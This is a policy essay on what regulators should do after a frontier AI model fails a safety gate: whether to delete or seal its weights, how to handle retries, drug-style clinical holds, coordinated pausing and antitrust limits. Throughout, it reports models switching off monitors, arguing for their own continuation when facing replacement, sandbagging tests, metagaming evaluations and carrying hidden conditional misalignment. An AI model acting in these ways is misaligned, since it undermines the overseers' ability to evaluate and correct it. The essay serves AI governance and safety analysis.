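Keeping M lets evaluators try to find out why it failed. If M switched off its monitor, they could test whether it does so in other settings, examine its internal workings and try to trace the behaviour to a particular part of training. Logs help, but evaluators can't use them to run a test that nobody thought of during the evaluation. Perez surveyed forty laws and other AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping systems. None fully set out what must be preserved afterwards. The Everalbum order did include an exception for evidence, but a rule for deleting a model after a failed gate needs a stronger one.

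Deletion also can't be undone if the failure turns out to be a mistake. If one failure in five were a false alarm and the developer then retrained the model at full cost, immediate deletion would waste an average of $100 million per failure, as well as time. Evaluators who knew this might hesitate to fail a model when the evidence was uncertain.

Anthropic's public promise to preserve model weights could conflict with deletion. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a step beyond anything seen at other AI labs. The promise has no exception for weights that Anthropic can't secure. It took effect in November 2025 and overlapped for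 almost four months with a company policy that might have required Anthropic to delete such weights.

The promise wouldn't cover M if the gate came before M was released and before staff had used it much. A regulator that wants to keep deletion as an option should therefore hold the evaluation early. If M has already become an important tool inside a company with such a commitment, deleting M would break that commitment.

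Anthropic's reasons for preserving models include safety as well as their value to users and researchers. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. The prospect of deletion might likewise give M more reason to cheat at the gate. Sealing the weights instead could weaken this incentive, though a model that aims to keep running might object to that too. It is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour at a real gate.

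Anthropic considers model welfare the most speculative reason to preserve weights. Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, and if the evidence for this becomes stronger, developers could run a preserved model again. This favors sealing when sealing and deletion are about equally secure, but it seems too uncertain to justify keeping a dangerous model that thieves have a good chance of obtaining.

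The strongest objection to keeping M is that its owner might later decide to bring it back. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and in *Model deprecations* it says it hopes to make other past models available again. This is harmless for an old model that passed its tests, but it shows why a developer alone should not have the power to bring back a model that failed. M could also change owners if its developer went bankrupt, because the weights might be among the developer's most valuable assets and creditors would want to sell them.

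The other danger is theft, which becomes more likely the longer the weights are kept. A 2% chance of theft each year would add up to about an 18% chance over ten years. But the harm thieves could do with M should fall over that time. After three years of sixfold annual gains, an equally capable model would cost about $2.3 million to train, so M would give a thief much less of an advantage. Most of the danger from a sealed copy therefore comes in the first two or three years, when researchers also have the most to learn from it.

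These considerations favour sealing over deletion for most failures, especially misaligned behaviour, where M itself is the main evidence. After an inconclusive test, the regulator needs M to repeat the test, and until then it should be enough to store M securely and limit its use. Deletion is the better choice when nobody can protect the weights from the people likely to want them. Anthropic's old clause covered that situation but let the company decide when it applied. A stricter version would give the developer perhaps 30 days to seal M to an outside inspector's satisfaction, and require deletion if the developer missed the deadline.

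## Conditions for a second attempt

Suppose M's developer has kept the weights, sealed or in restricted use, and wants to attempt the gate for 3×10^26 FLOP again. Forbidding every retry would be too harsh, because some failures are false alarms and developers can fix the causes of others. But unlimited retries would eventually let even an unsafe model pass.

### What repeated attempts do to the evidence

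Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing the gate's test. If it takes the test n times and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.9^n

which comes to 41% after five attempts, 52% after seven and 65% after ten.

A pass is also weaker evidence of safety when the developer can make several attempts. Suppose a safe model passes the test 90% of the time, an unsafe model passes 10% of the time, and evaluators initially give M a 50% chance of being safe. If M passes a single test, they can be 90% sure that it is safe. If the developer may make five independent attempts and reports only that M passed, they can be only 71% sure, because almost all safe models would pass at least once, but so would 41% of unsafe ones. With unlimited attempts, every model eventually passes, so a pass leaves the evaluators at 50%.

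Counting the failures as well as the passes recovers the lost information. By Bayes' rule,

odds that M is safe after a result = odds before × P(result if safe) ÷ P(result if unsafe)

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and a failure divides them by 9. M starts at even odds, so its failure lowers them to 1 to 9, or a 10% chance that it is safe. If M is unchanged, one new pass only returns it to even odds. It needs a second pass to reach 9 to 1, the same odds as a model that passed on its first attempt.

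How much a failure should count depends on the test. Suppose a stricter test passes only 60% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 12, while a failure divides them by only about 2.4, because many safe models fail too. After a failure followed by a pass, the odds that M is safe are about 5 to 1. A regulator would need estimates of both error rates to decide how many passes to require, and nobody has measured them for a real compute gate. Evaluators could estimate how often unsafe models pass by testing models with deliberately planted faults. Estimating how often safe models fail is harder, because it requires models that everyone agrees are safe.

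The calculation changes if the developer has repaired M, since the failure is evidence about the old version. The table assumes that the repair doesn't harm a safe model or help an unsafe one pass.

| Chance that the repair removes the fault | Chance that M is safe before the retry | After one fresh pass | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 19% | 68% | 95% |
| 50% | 55% | 92% | 99% |
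| 90% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A repair with an even chance of working is worth slightly more than an extra pass. The developer should therefore have to submit M for another test and show why its repair probably worked.

### When results are not independent

These figures assume that errors in one test are unrelated to errors in the next. That is far from true when the same weights are given the same questions. If M has a fault that the questions don't test for, it will pass every time, and the tenth pass will add almost no evidence to the first.

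After a failure, later passes are weaker evidence of safety because the developer learns from the failed test. Suppose the developer trains M on similar material, which raises an unsafe model's chance of passing similar tests from 10% to 50%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that M is safe by 1.8 instead of 9. Even if the results were otherwise independent, M would need eight passes to offset the failure and match a model that passed on its first attempt.

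Some models also underperform on purpose, which can make the same error recur across tests. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, would sometimes do this to keep its capabilities and pursue a long-term goal. A model that did so consistently would hide the same ability in every test, so a series of reassuring results would all be wrong.

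OpenAI has described a related problem that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about the test and what will earn a reward. The model may correctly recognise an alignment evaluation in which it ought to refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the evaluators reward obedience. After reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that OpenAI struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in an alignment evaluation. If M failed the gate because it guessed wrong in this way, passing the retry might mean only that it guessed correctly the second time.

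### Whether retraining removes a fault

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common repairs remove a fault or only hide it. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

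In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then, as a developer might after a failed test, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The instruction resembled the insecure training data but did not ask for anything harmful.

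After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. The original GPT-4o gave none.

The retraining had reduced that rate considerably, but misaligned answers this rare are easy to miss. An evaluator who happened to try the right instruction and collected 100 answers would have only about a one in three chance of seeing any misaligned answers. A 95% chance would require about 730 answers.

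The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in the same training round. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the plain questions and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%. Adding the coding instruction raised the rates to 22% and 31%. In a similar experiment with recipes, the researchers made only the fish dishes poisonous. With 20% poisonous recipes in its training, GPT-4o behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip. A developer that suspects a few bad practice tasks in M's training shouldn't assume that many good ones will cancel them out.

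Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used on its own models. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to repeat it in other situations. Training on one dataset led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when questions came in a particular format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. With it, seven out of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers put the training instruction back into the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's roughly halved the misalignment that the training instruction brought out.

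These were small experiments on models that the researchers had made faulty on purpose, and the researchers knew which cues to try. They still think the repairs may be worth using, since all of them reduced bad behaviour. A clean score on the original test is therefore weak evidence that M's fault has gone. Evaluators should also test M in situations that resemble the training that caused the fault. They can only do that if somebody has found the cause and the developer gives them the training records.

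A repair can also change behaviour that was not part of the original problem. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers planted faults in models and then trained the models to behave more consistently, which suppressed some of the faults. But the average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that uses harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The paper's main text describes higher scores as safer, while a figure caption describes them as greater compliance with harmful requests, which matches the benchmark's usual scale. If the caption is correct, the training made almost all the models somewhat easier to misuse. That is a good reason to repeat the whole evaluation on a retry, including the parts that M passed.

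### Matching the conditions to the failure

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that after a failed evaluation, the developer should contain the model, find out why it failed, make it safer and add controls before resuming. They suggested that the standard for resuming could be higher than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. This fits the calculation above, in which a failed model needs more than one pass. They left the details open and expected that the decision would require some discretion.

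If M failed because it has a dangerous capability, such as hacking, without adequate safeguards, the main condition should be a documented change to the safeguards. A long investigation into why M is good at hacking would add little. Evaluators need a list of what the developer has changed, evidence that each measure works, and an argument that the measures would still work for M's larger successor. Then they should attack the new safeguards with methods that the developer hasn't seen. A waiting period can also help if software companies use it to fix the flaws that M can exploit.

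If M failed because of misaligned behaviour, waiting won't fix it, so the first condition should be that the developer has diagnosed the cause. A convincing diagnosis would lead to a prediction that evaluators can check. For example, if the developer blames a flawed practice environment, it could train two smaller models, one with the environment and one without, and see whether only the first develops the fault. That result wouldn't prove that the environment caused the fault in M, because some faults may appear only in larger models, but it would be much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

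The developer should then preferably return to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, or train a new model (as OpenAI planned to do after the September escape), rather than train the behaviour out of M.

Sometimes nobody will find the cause. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that research into a model's inner workings was too slow to be practical during a pause. Two fresh passes would be enough in theory for an undiagnosed M, but only if the tests were independent, which is hardest to believe when a model misbehaved during its evaluation. Refusing a retry with those weights and requiring a new model would be safer.

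Every retry should use unseen tests, whatever the reason for the failure. The developer needs to see examples of the failure to find its cause, but could also train M on them. Evaluators could divide their tests before the first attempt, disclose one part if M fails, and keep the rest for later. The reserved tests should differ from the disclosed ones in format and setting as well as wording, because the experiments on conditional misalignment found faults that depended on those details. Each retry uses up some of these tests, and good ones take a lot of work to make.

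A different evaluator is most useful when the first one's methods are in dispute, because two organisations are less likely to make the same mistake. But the developer shouldn't choose the second evaluator. If the developer could try five evaluators in turn, and each had an independent 10% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one would pass it would again be 41%. The first result should stay on the record alongside the second.

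A cap on the number of attempts limits the chance that an unsafe model will pass. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 19% in two attempts and 27% in three. A 90-day wait between attempts would allow about four a year, which would raise the chance to 34%.

Requiring more passes at each new attempt works better, at least in theory. Suppose M needs one pass at the first attempt, two passes in a row at the second, three at the third and so on. Even with no limit on attempts, an unsafe model's chance of ever getting through is about 11%, hardly more than with a single attempt. A safe model still has a 99.5% chance of getting through within three attempts. In practice, evaluators would soon run out of independent tests, so it makes sense to also cap the number of attempts at perhaps three.

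The count of attempts should include those made with closely related models. Otherwise, the developer could submit ten slightly different versions of M, each as a first attempt, which would give an unsafe design up to a 65% chance of passing at least once. A model trained from scratch could start a new count, but the developer should still have to explain the earlier failure. Developers can also test versions privately and submit only the one that scores best. To limit this, a regulator could require them to log their internal evaluations and disclose the results when they submit the model.

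### After an inconclusive test

If the test software broke for reasons unrelated to M, a safe model and an unsafe one were equally likely to get an inconclusive result, so the result doesn't change the odds that M is safe. The evaluators should repair the test, run it again, and count the repeat as M's first attempt. M shouldn't need an extra pass or a diagnosis, and the developer shouldn't have to wait longer than the repair takes.

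An inconclusive result is evidence that M is unsafe if unsafe models produce such results more often than safe ones. Suppose 30% of unsafe models would recognise the test and change their behaviour enough to make the result inconclusive, compared with 10% of safe ones. If M was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, an inconclusive result lowers the chance that it is safe to 25%. The evaluators then need a test that is harder to recognise, and M should have to pass more than once.

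Exempting inconclusive tests from the count of attempts gives the developer a reason to challenge every bad result. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each test, and the developer gets half of its failures declared invalid and retested. The model's chance of passing what is officially one attempt rises to 18%. Evaluators should therefore write down in advance what would make a test invalid, and check those conditions before they see the score.

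### Clinical holds on drug trials

US drug regulation has a well-developed procedure for second attempts. A company that wants to test a new drug in people first submits an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way.

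Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the FDA's grounds for putting a first trial in humans on hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, misleading information given to them, and too little information to assess the risks. The last ground is a precedent for treating an inconclusive evaluation as a failure. For later trials, the grounds also include a design that is clearly unable to meet the study's objectives.

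During a hold on a running trial, nobody new may receive the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold, but it can skip this if patients face immediate and serious risk. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it.

According to FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for staff at the agency's drug centre, the hold letter must give specific reasons for the hold and list what the company has to do. It must also separate those reasons from lesser concerns that don't justify a hold. The company then sends a "complete response", one that addresses every listed deficiency. If the response leaves something out, staff tell the company within 14 days, and the time limit for a decision doesn't start.

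The FDA has 30 days to reply to a complete response with reasons. It can lift the hold, keep it or allow some of the work to go ahead. A complete response can still fail because it may address a deficiency without resolving it, and the FDA can also raise new problems that it finds in the response. If the agency misses its deadline, the hold stays in place, whereas a new trial can begin if the FDA doesn't reply.

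*Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* gives an example of a partial lift. In July 2014, the FDA put a trial of the Ebola drug TKM-Ebola on hold because healthy volunteers had shown raised levels of cytokines, proteins involved in immune responses. In August, during the West African epidemic, it changed this to a partial hold, which allowed infected patients to receive the drug. If the new evidence from M's retry did not justify the full step, a regulator could similarly allow a smaller one, perhaps to 1.5×10^26 FLOP.

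Holds are fairly common, and many are temporary. The FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies announced from 2020 to 2022, the FDA later lifted about 80%, after an average of 6.2 months.

*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, including 29 for toxicity and seven for manufacturing. Toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve, and manufacturing holds took 108. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* notes that companies decide what to disclose. The publicly known cases may therefore not be typical.

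Snyder and colleagues found that small and medium-sized biotechnology firms lost a median of 15% of their market value after a toxicity hold, while the median for large drug companies was zero. A failed gate might likewise do far more harm to a developer with one main model than to a technology company with many other products.

The hold rules set no fixed limit on attempts, but if all of an application's trials remain on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive. After five years of inactivity, the FDA may begin terminating it. The company can contest a proposed termination and ask for a hearing. If there is an immediate and substantial danger to health, the FDA terminates the application at once and offers the hearing afterwards.

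Repeated failures are also common when companies apply to sell a drug, a later stage with its own procedure. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* examined 260 applications for HIV drugs intended for countries with limited resources. The FDA issued at least one deficiency letter for 95 of them. Of these, 42 received a second letter, 20 received a third, and one received six in total. Most of the problems concerned manufacturing and chemistry, labelling or the inspection of facilities, which a company can usually correct and a regulator can check. Allowing an open-ended series of attempts is more reasonable for these faults than for a model that may have learned to hide its behaviour.

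The clinical hold would suit M's case in several respects. The developer would receive a written list of deficiencies and have to answer all of them, whoever rules on the retry would have a deadline, and the hold would continue if the deadline passed. But M's developer could train M to pass a test it knew about, whereas a drug's toxicity doesn't change because the company knows how the FDA will test for it. The list should therefore describe the failure and the evidence required without revealing the next test. M or its replacement would also have to go through a new evaluation, because a written response wouldn't be enough.

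Algorithms also improve while the developer prepares its response, which makes the refused run more powerful. If they improve sixfold a year and the retry comes after 108 days, a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP will achieve as much as a run of about 5.1×10^26 FLOP would have on the day M failed. The evaluators would have to judge whether M's results justify that larger step, or lower the requested ceiling to about 1.8×10^26 FLOP to keep the step the same size.

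## Whether rival developers must stop too

While M's developer prepares its second attempt, other companies may be training larger models. A regulator has to decide whether M's failure stops only its developer, every company at the same ceiling, or only those that use a similar method.

### What each rule rewards

Suppose two rivals, B and C, have each trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. B bought many of its reinforcement learning environments from the same supplier as M's developer, while C built its own. Suppose also that a six-month hold costs a company $1 billion in delayed revenue, and that $3 billion of business moves from companies that must stop to those that don't.

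| Who has to stop | M's developer | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only M's developer | −$4 billion | +$1.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| M's developer and B | −$2.5 billion | −$2.5 billion | +$3 billion |
| All three | −$1 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |

If M's developer has to stop alone, it loses $4 billion, three quarters of which goes to its rivals, so it has a strong reason to hide a bad result or avoid looking for one. B and C would want the evaluators to be strict with M. Their criticism could be useful, because they know where models like M tend to go wrong, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate.

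If all three companies must stop when M fails, M's developer saves only $1 billion by hiding the failure and doesn't fall behind its rivals by reporting it. But B and C lose money because of a model that isn't theirs. All three companies would want the evaluators to pass M, and they might dispute a failure together. An evaluator that relies on the same companies for work and access would find that pressure hard to resist.

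If the rule depends on method, B has $2.5 billion at stake in showing that its training differs from M's, and even more to gain if it can keep selling while M's developer waits. C would argue the opposite. To settle this, the regulator would need training details that only the companies have.

False alarms also become more common when one failure stops everyone. If a test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, three companies with safe models have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm at each gate. With six companies, the chance is 47%.

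A hold on all developers would still affect some more than others. A fourth company, whose best model used 3×10^25 FLOP, could keep training up to 10^26 while the leaders waited. It might even submit a model it expected to fail, to trigger a hold. Alaga and Schuett foresaw that companies might trigger pauses to catch up with rivals or delay them. They hoped that open evaluations and whistleblowers would prevent this, since the deception would probably require several teams to cooperate.

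Whether M's failure is evidence about the rivals' models depends on why M failed. If M can break into widely used software, the rivals' models probably can too, because they are about as large and as recent, though their safeguards may be better. If M switched off its monitor because of a flawed practice environment, there is good reason to suspect that B's model would do the same, and less reason to suspect C's. If M recognised the test, any passes by B's and C's models on the same test are also in doubt.

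A short stop for everyone, followed by a separate decision for each company, would fit these differences better than any of the three rules alone. After M failed, no company could start a run above 10^26 FLOP until evaluators had given its own model the test that M failed, or a repaired version of that test. C might be free to resume within weeks, so a false alarm about M would delay it much less than a six-month hold would. B would also have to check its environments for the flaw. M's developer would still fall behind once C resumed, so it would still have some reason to hide a failure, and the regulator would need penalties for concealment.

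### The five steps of *Coordinated Pausing*

Alaga and Schuett's scheme stops everyone whose model is similar to the one that failed:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training, fine-tuning and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research.
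3. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the failed model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards, preferably under a third party's supervision.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a set standard of safety.

"Similar" could refer to a model's architecture, size, training data or compute, and Alaga and Schuett don't specify which. In M's case, both rivals have to stop if the measure is compute, but perhaps only B does if it is training data.

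The scheme covers dangerous capabilities and sets a high bar for pausing, because pauses are so disruptive. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme could be extended to misaligned behaviour, which would be necessary if M had failed for that reason. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the pause.

| Version | Who informs the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
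|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

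Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least and would use it only until something stronger was available. Under a pausing agreement, a company could still break its promise if paying the penalty was cheaper than stopping, for example if stopping would cost it $1 billion and the penalty was $500 million. They suggest tying penalties to revenue, but doubt that companies would sign a binding agreement at all.

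They find the mutual auditor particularly promising, and in 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, which later became METR, could fill the role. All the companies would hire the same auditor, let it report any failure to the others, and promise to stop and restart when it told them to. If companies hired different auditors, agreeing on what counted as a failure would be difficult. But a single auditor would face the problem in the table above, since every client would lose money if the auditor failed M.

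They want the law to eventually require pauses, because only then would a democratic government take part in the decision. They expect legislation to be slow and companies to lobby for weaker rules, and warn that regulators may be reluctant to enforce them.

Another practical problem is that evaluators may test a different model from the one the company releases, as happened with GPT-4. Auditors could compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, but companies often keep updating a model after its release. A pause might also help China catch up. Alaga and Schuett considered this worry overblown, partly because they expected pauses to be short and partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The second reason is less convincing now that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 has come close to Anthropic's Mythos at hacking.

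### Competition law and the slowdown of 2026

Private agreements to stop may also be illegal. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. If B and C promised M's developer to stop whenever it did, they might break both laws. Alaga and Schuett say that American courts might not accept a public benefit as a defence. They suggest that each company make its own commitment without discussing it with rivals, and that an auditor or regulator pass on news of failures.

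Events in 2026 tested these warnings. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

The plaintiffs argue that an agreed slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If their argument succeeds, M's developer could stop on its own and the government could stop everyone, but the three companies couldn't agree to stop together.

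The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is evidence for the incentive in the table's first row, although the plaintiffs use it to argue that the companies were already coordinating.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Congress seems unlikely to grant a broad exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations. But Huamani reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful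 companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow down for safety. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. One expert doubted that agencies could legally weigh lost competition against safety, citing a Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. This is a serious problem for a private collective hold, whose purpose is to give up some competition for safety, and a good reason to put the duty to stop in law.

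The companies have adopted much less than any of this. The White House accord of September is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it doesn't oblige a company to stop when a rival's model fails.

OpenAI's pauses that year applied only to OpenAI. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level at which the company had promised to pause, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Without a declared failure, its rivals would have had nothing to respond to, even if they had promised to act on one. A mutual auditor is more realistic now than it was in 2023, since METR has studied both OpenAI's internal systems and the pace of Anthropic's models. The companies would still have to promise to stop when a rival's model fails.

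Competition also affects companies that would rather slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could slow down at any time, but that competition has helped drive their progress and the White House wants to stay ahead of China. A domestic law could remove the competitive pressure between these companies, but not the pressure to stay ahead of China.

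### When the rival is another country

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, would extend the limits to China. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would enforce this by accounting for about 98.5% of existing AI chips and moving them to data centres that both could inspect. Companies would keep training under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together, at the same rate.

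If the ceiling rises only when both governments act, either one can block an increase after a model fails. That could restrict every company in both countries, including those whose models had passed. It does not address dangerous methods that companies can already use below the ceiling.

In the plan's example of such a dispute, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while people are using it. Chinese regulators think this is acceptable. American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it, because safety cases depend on testing a model before its release. The American president and Xi Jinping argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. In general, countries ban a training practice everywhere if most of them consider it unsafe, with more powerful countries' views counting for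 more.

Under Plan A, experts would decide first, and political leaders would settle any disagreement among them. The ban would apply to any company that used the method. In M's case, it would stop B if B's environments had the same flaw, but it would not affect C.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that this is hardly a procedure. International agreements usually limit how much raw power decides a dispute, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is meant to do. Under Plan A, each country could also destroy much of the other's computing if the deal broke down, so both would want to know how they would settle a disagreement before it went that far. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present. The author also invited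 critics to propose something better.

The reply is reasonable if the alternative is no agreement, but M's developer still wouldn't know whether it had to stop. Governments could agree in advance that companies must suspend a disputed method until both sides approve it. That would let each side veto the other's best ideas, so the rule would need a time limit or an assessor that both trusted.

The critique also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it. No instrument gives such a clear signal that an AI system is dangerous. Inspectors may count chips accurately and still disagree about whether M's safety case is sound. The plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate a risk because they want the project to succeed.

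Some of the chips would also be out of inspectors' sight. If a country had the equivalent of a million A100 chips, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000. They could repeat M's training run in about eight months at full theoretical speed, or in about two years at a third of that speed, which is more realistic. Inspectors might never see a hidden project copy a banned method from M. That is a much smaller task than reaching an intelligence explosion, which would take a hidden project more than a decade, according to an estimate reported in *Introducing Plan A*.

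*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that defines more clearly who would judge. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Other proposals the paper reviews would start regulation at thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and M and both rivals' models would be well above all of these. A network that already oversaw all three companies could test B's and C's models without first negotiating with either company.

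The institutes would still depend on imperfect tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can greatly affect its results, and that the UK's institute has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a dispute about the burden of proof. The researcher Righetti wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers to stop development, such as a controlled trial of whether AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed treaties of their own, argue that developers should have to prove their models are safe.

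A gate puts the burden of proof on M's developer, as Miotti and Wasil want. But Righetti's approach becomes more attractive when M's failure also stops C, which may have done nothing wrong, because the evidence then has to convince companies and governments that would rather not believe it.

### Slowing down alone

Without an agreement with China, the United States could still hold back its own companies. Amodei thinks this is worthwhile, although he rejects a full pause. He believes the risks depend largely on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make them very small. His plan starts with placing outside evaluators inside companies. Democratic governments and industry would then set the pace together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also argues that one company's good example can push others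 to copy it, because employees and customers prefer responsible developers.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. It would accept either Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If China refused, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

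The main disagreement is about how long safety will take. The critique of Plan A puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. If American models did not improve during a national hold, repairing M's safeguards in two months would use up a quarter of that lead, which Amodei's approach could probably tolerate. Spending three years on a fault that nobody understands would use up the lead several times over. The country would then need an agreement, or would have to lift the hold before the fault was fixed.

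Lifland's estimates suggest that current measures gain little time. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of that research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this. These forecasts are uncertain, but they are a reason not to rely on a narrow hold at one company.

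If the United States paused first, China could catch up, which could weaken its reason to sign a deal while talks were going on. In replying to the critique, the Plan A author wrote that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. Pausing first would also signal that the United States is serious, which might make up for this, but nobody has tested whether it would.

Lifland supports letting the government block dangerous training and releases, even though officials would have to make contested judgements. But the group prefers to limit how much compute companies can use for AI research, which would slow every company at once, whether or not any model has failed. This would avoid the dispute over whether B and C should be held back because M failed, but it would also reward a company less for making its model safe.

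### What to share about a failure

Rival developers B and C can't check their own models for the fault that made model M fail unless someone tells them what it was. A notice that M failed, with no details, would alarm them without helping. But they, or anyone who stole a full report, could use it to reproduce the danger.

| Why M failed | What B and C need to know | What the evaluators should keep restricted |
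|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability without adequate safeguards | What kinds of systems M broke into, what tools and time it had, and which safeguards failed | Working attack code, unrepaired software flaws and the training method that produced the ability |
| Misaligned behaviour | What M did, which part of its training may have caused it, and how to look for the same behaviour | Unused tests and exact instructions for evading a monitor |
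| Inconclusive test | What went wrong and which earlier results relied on the same test | The replacement test |

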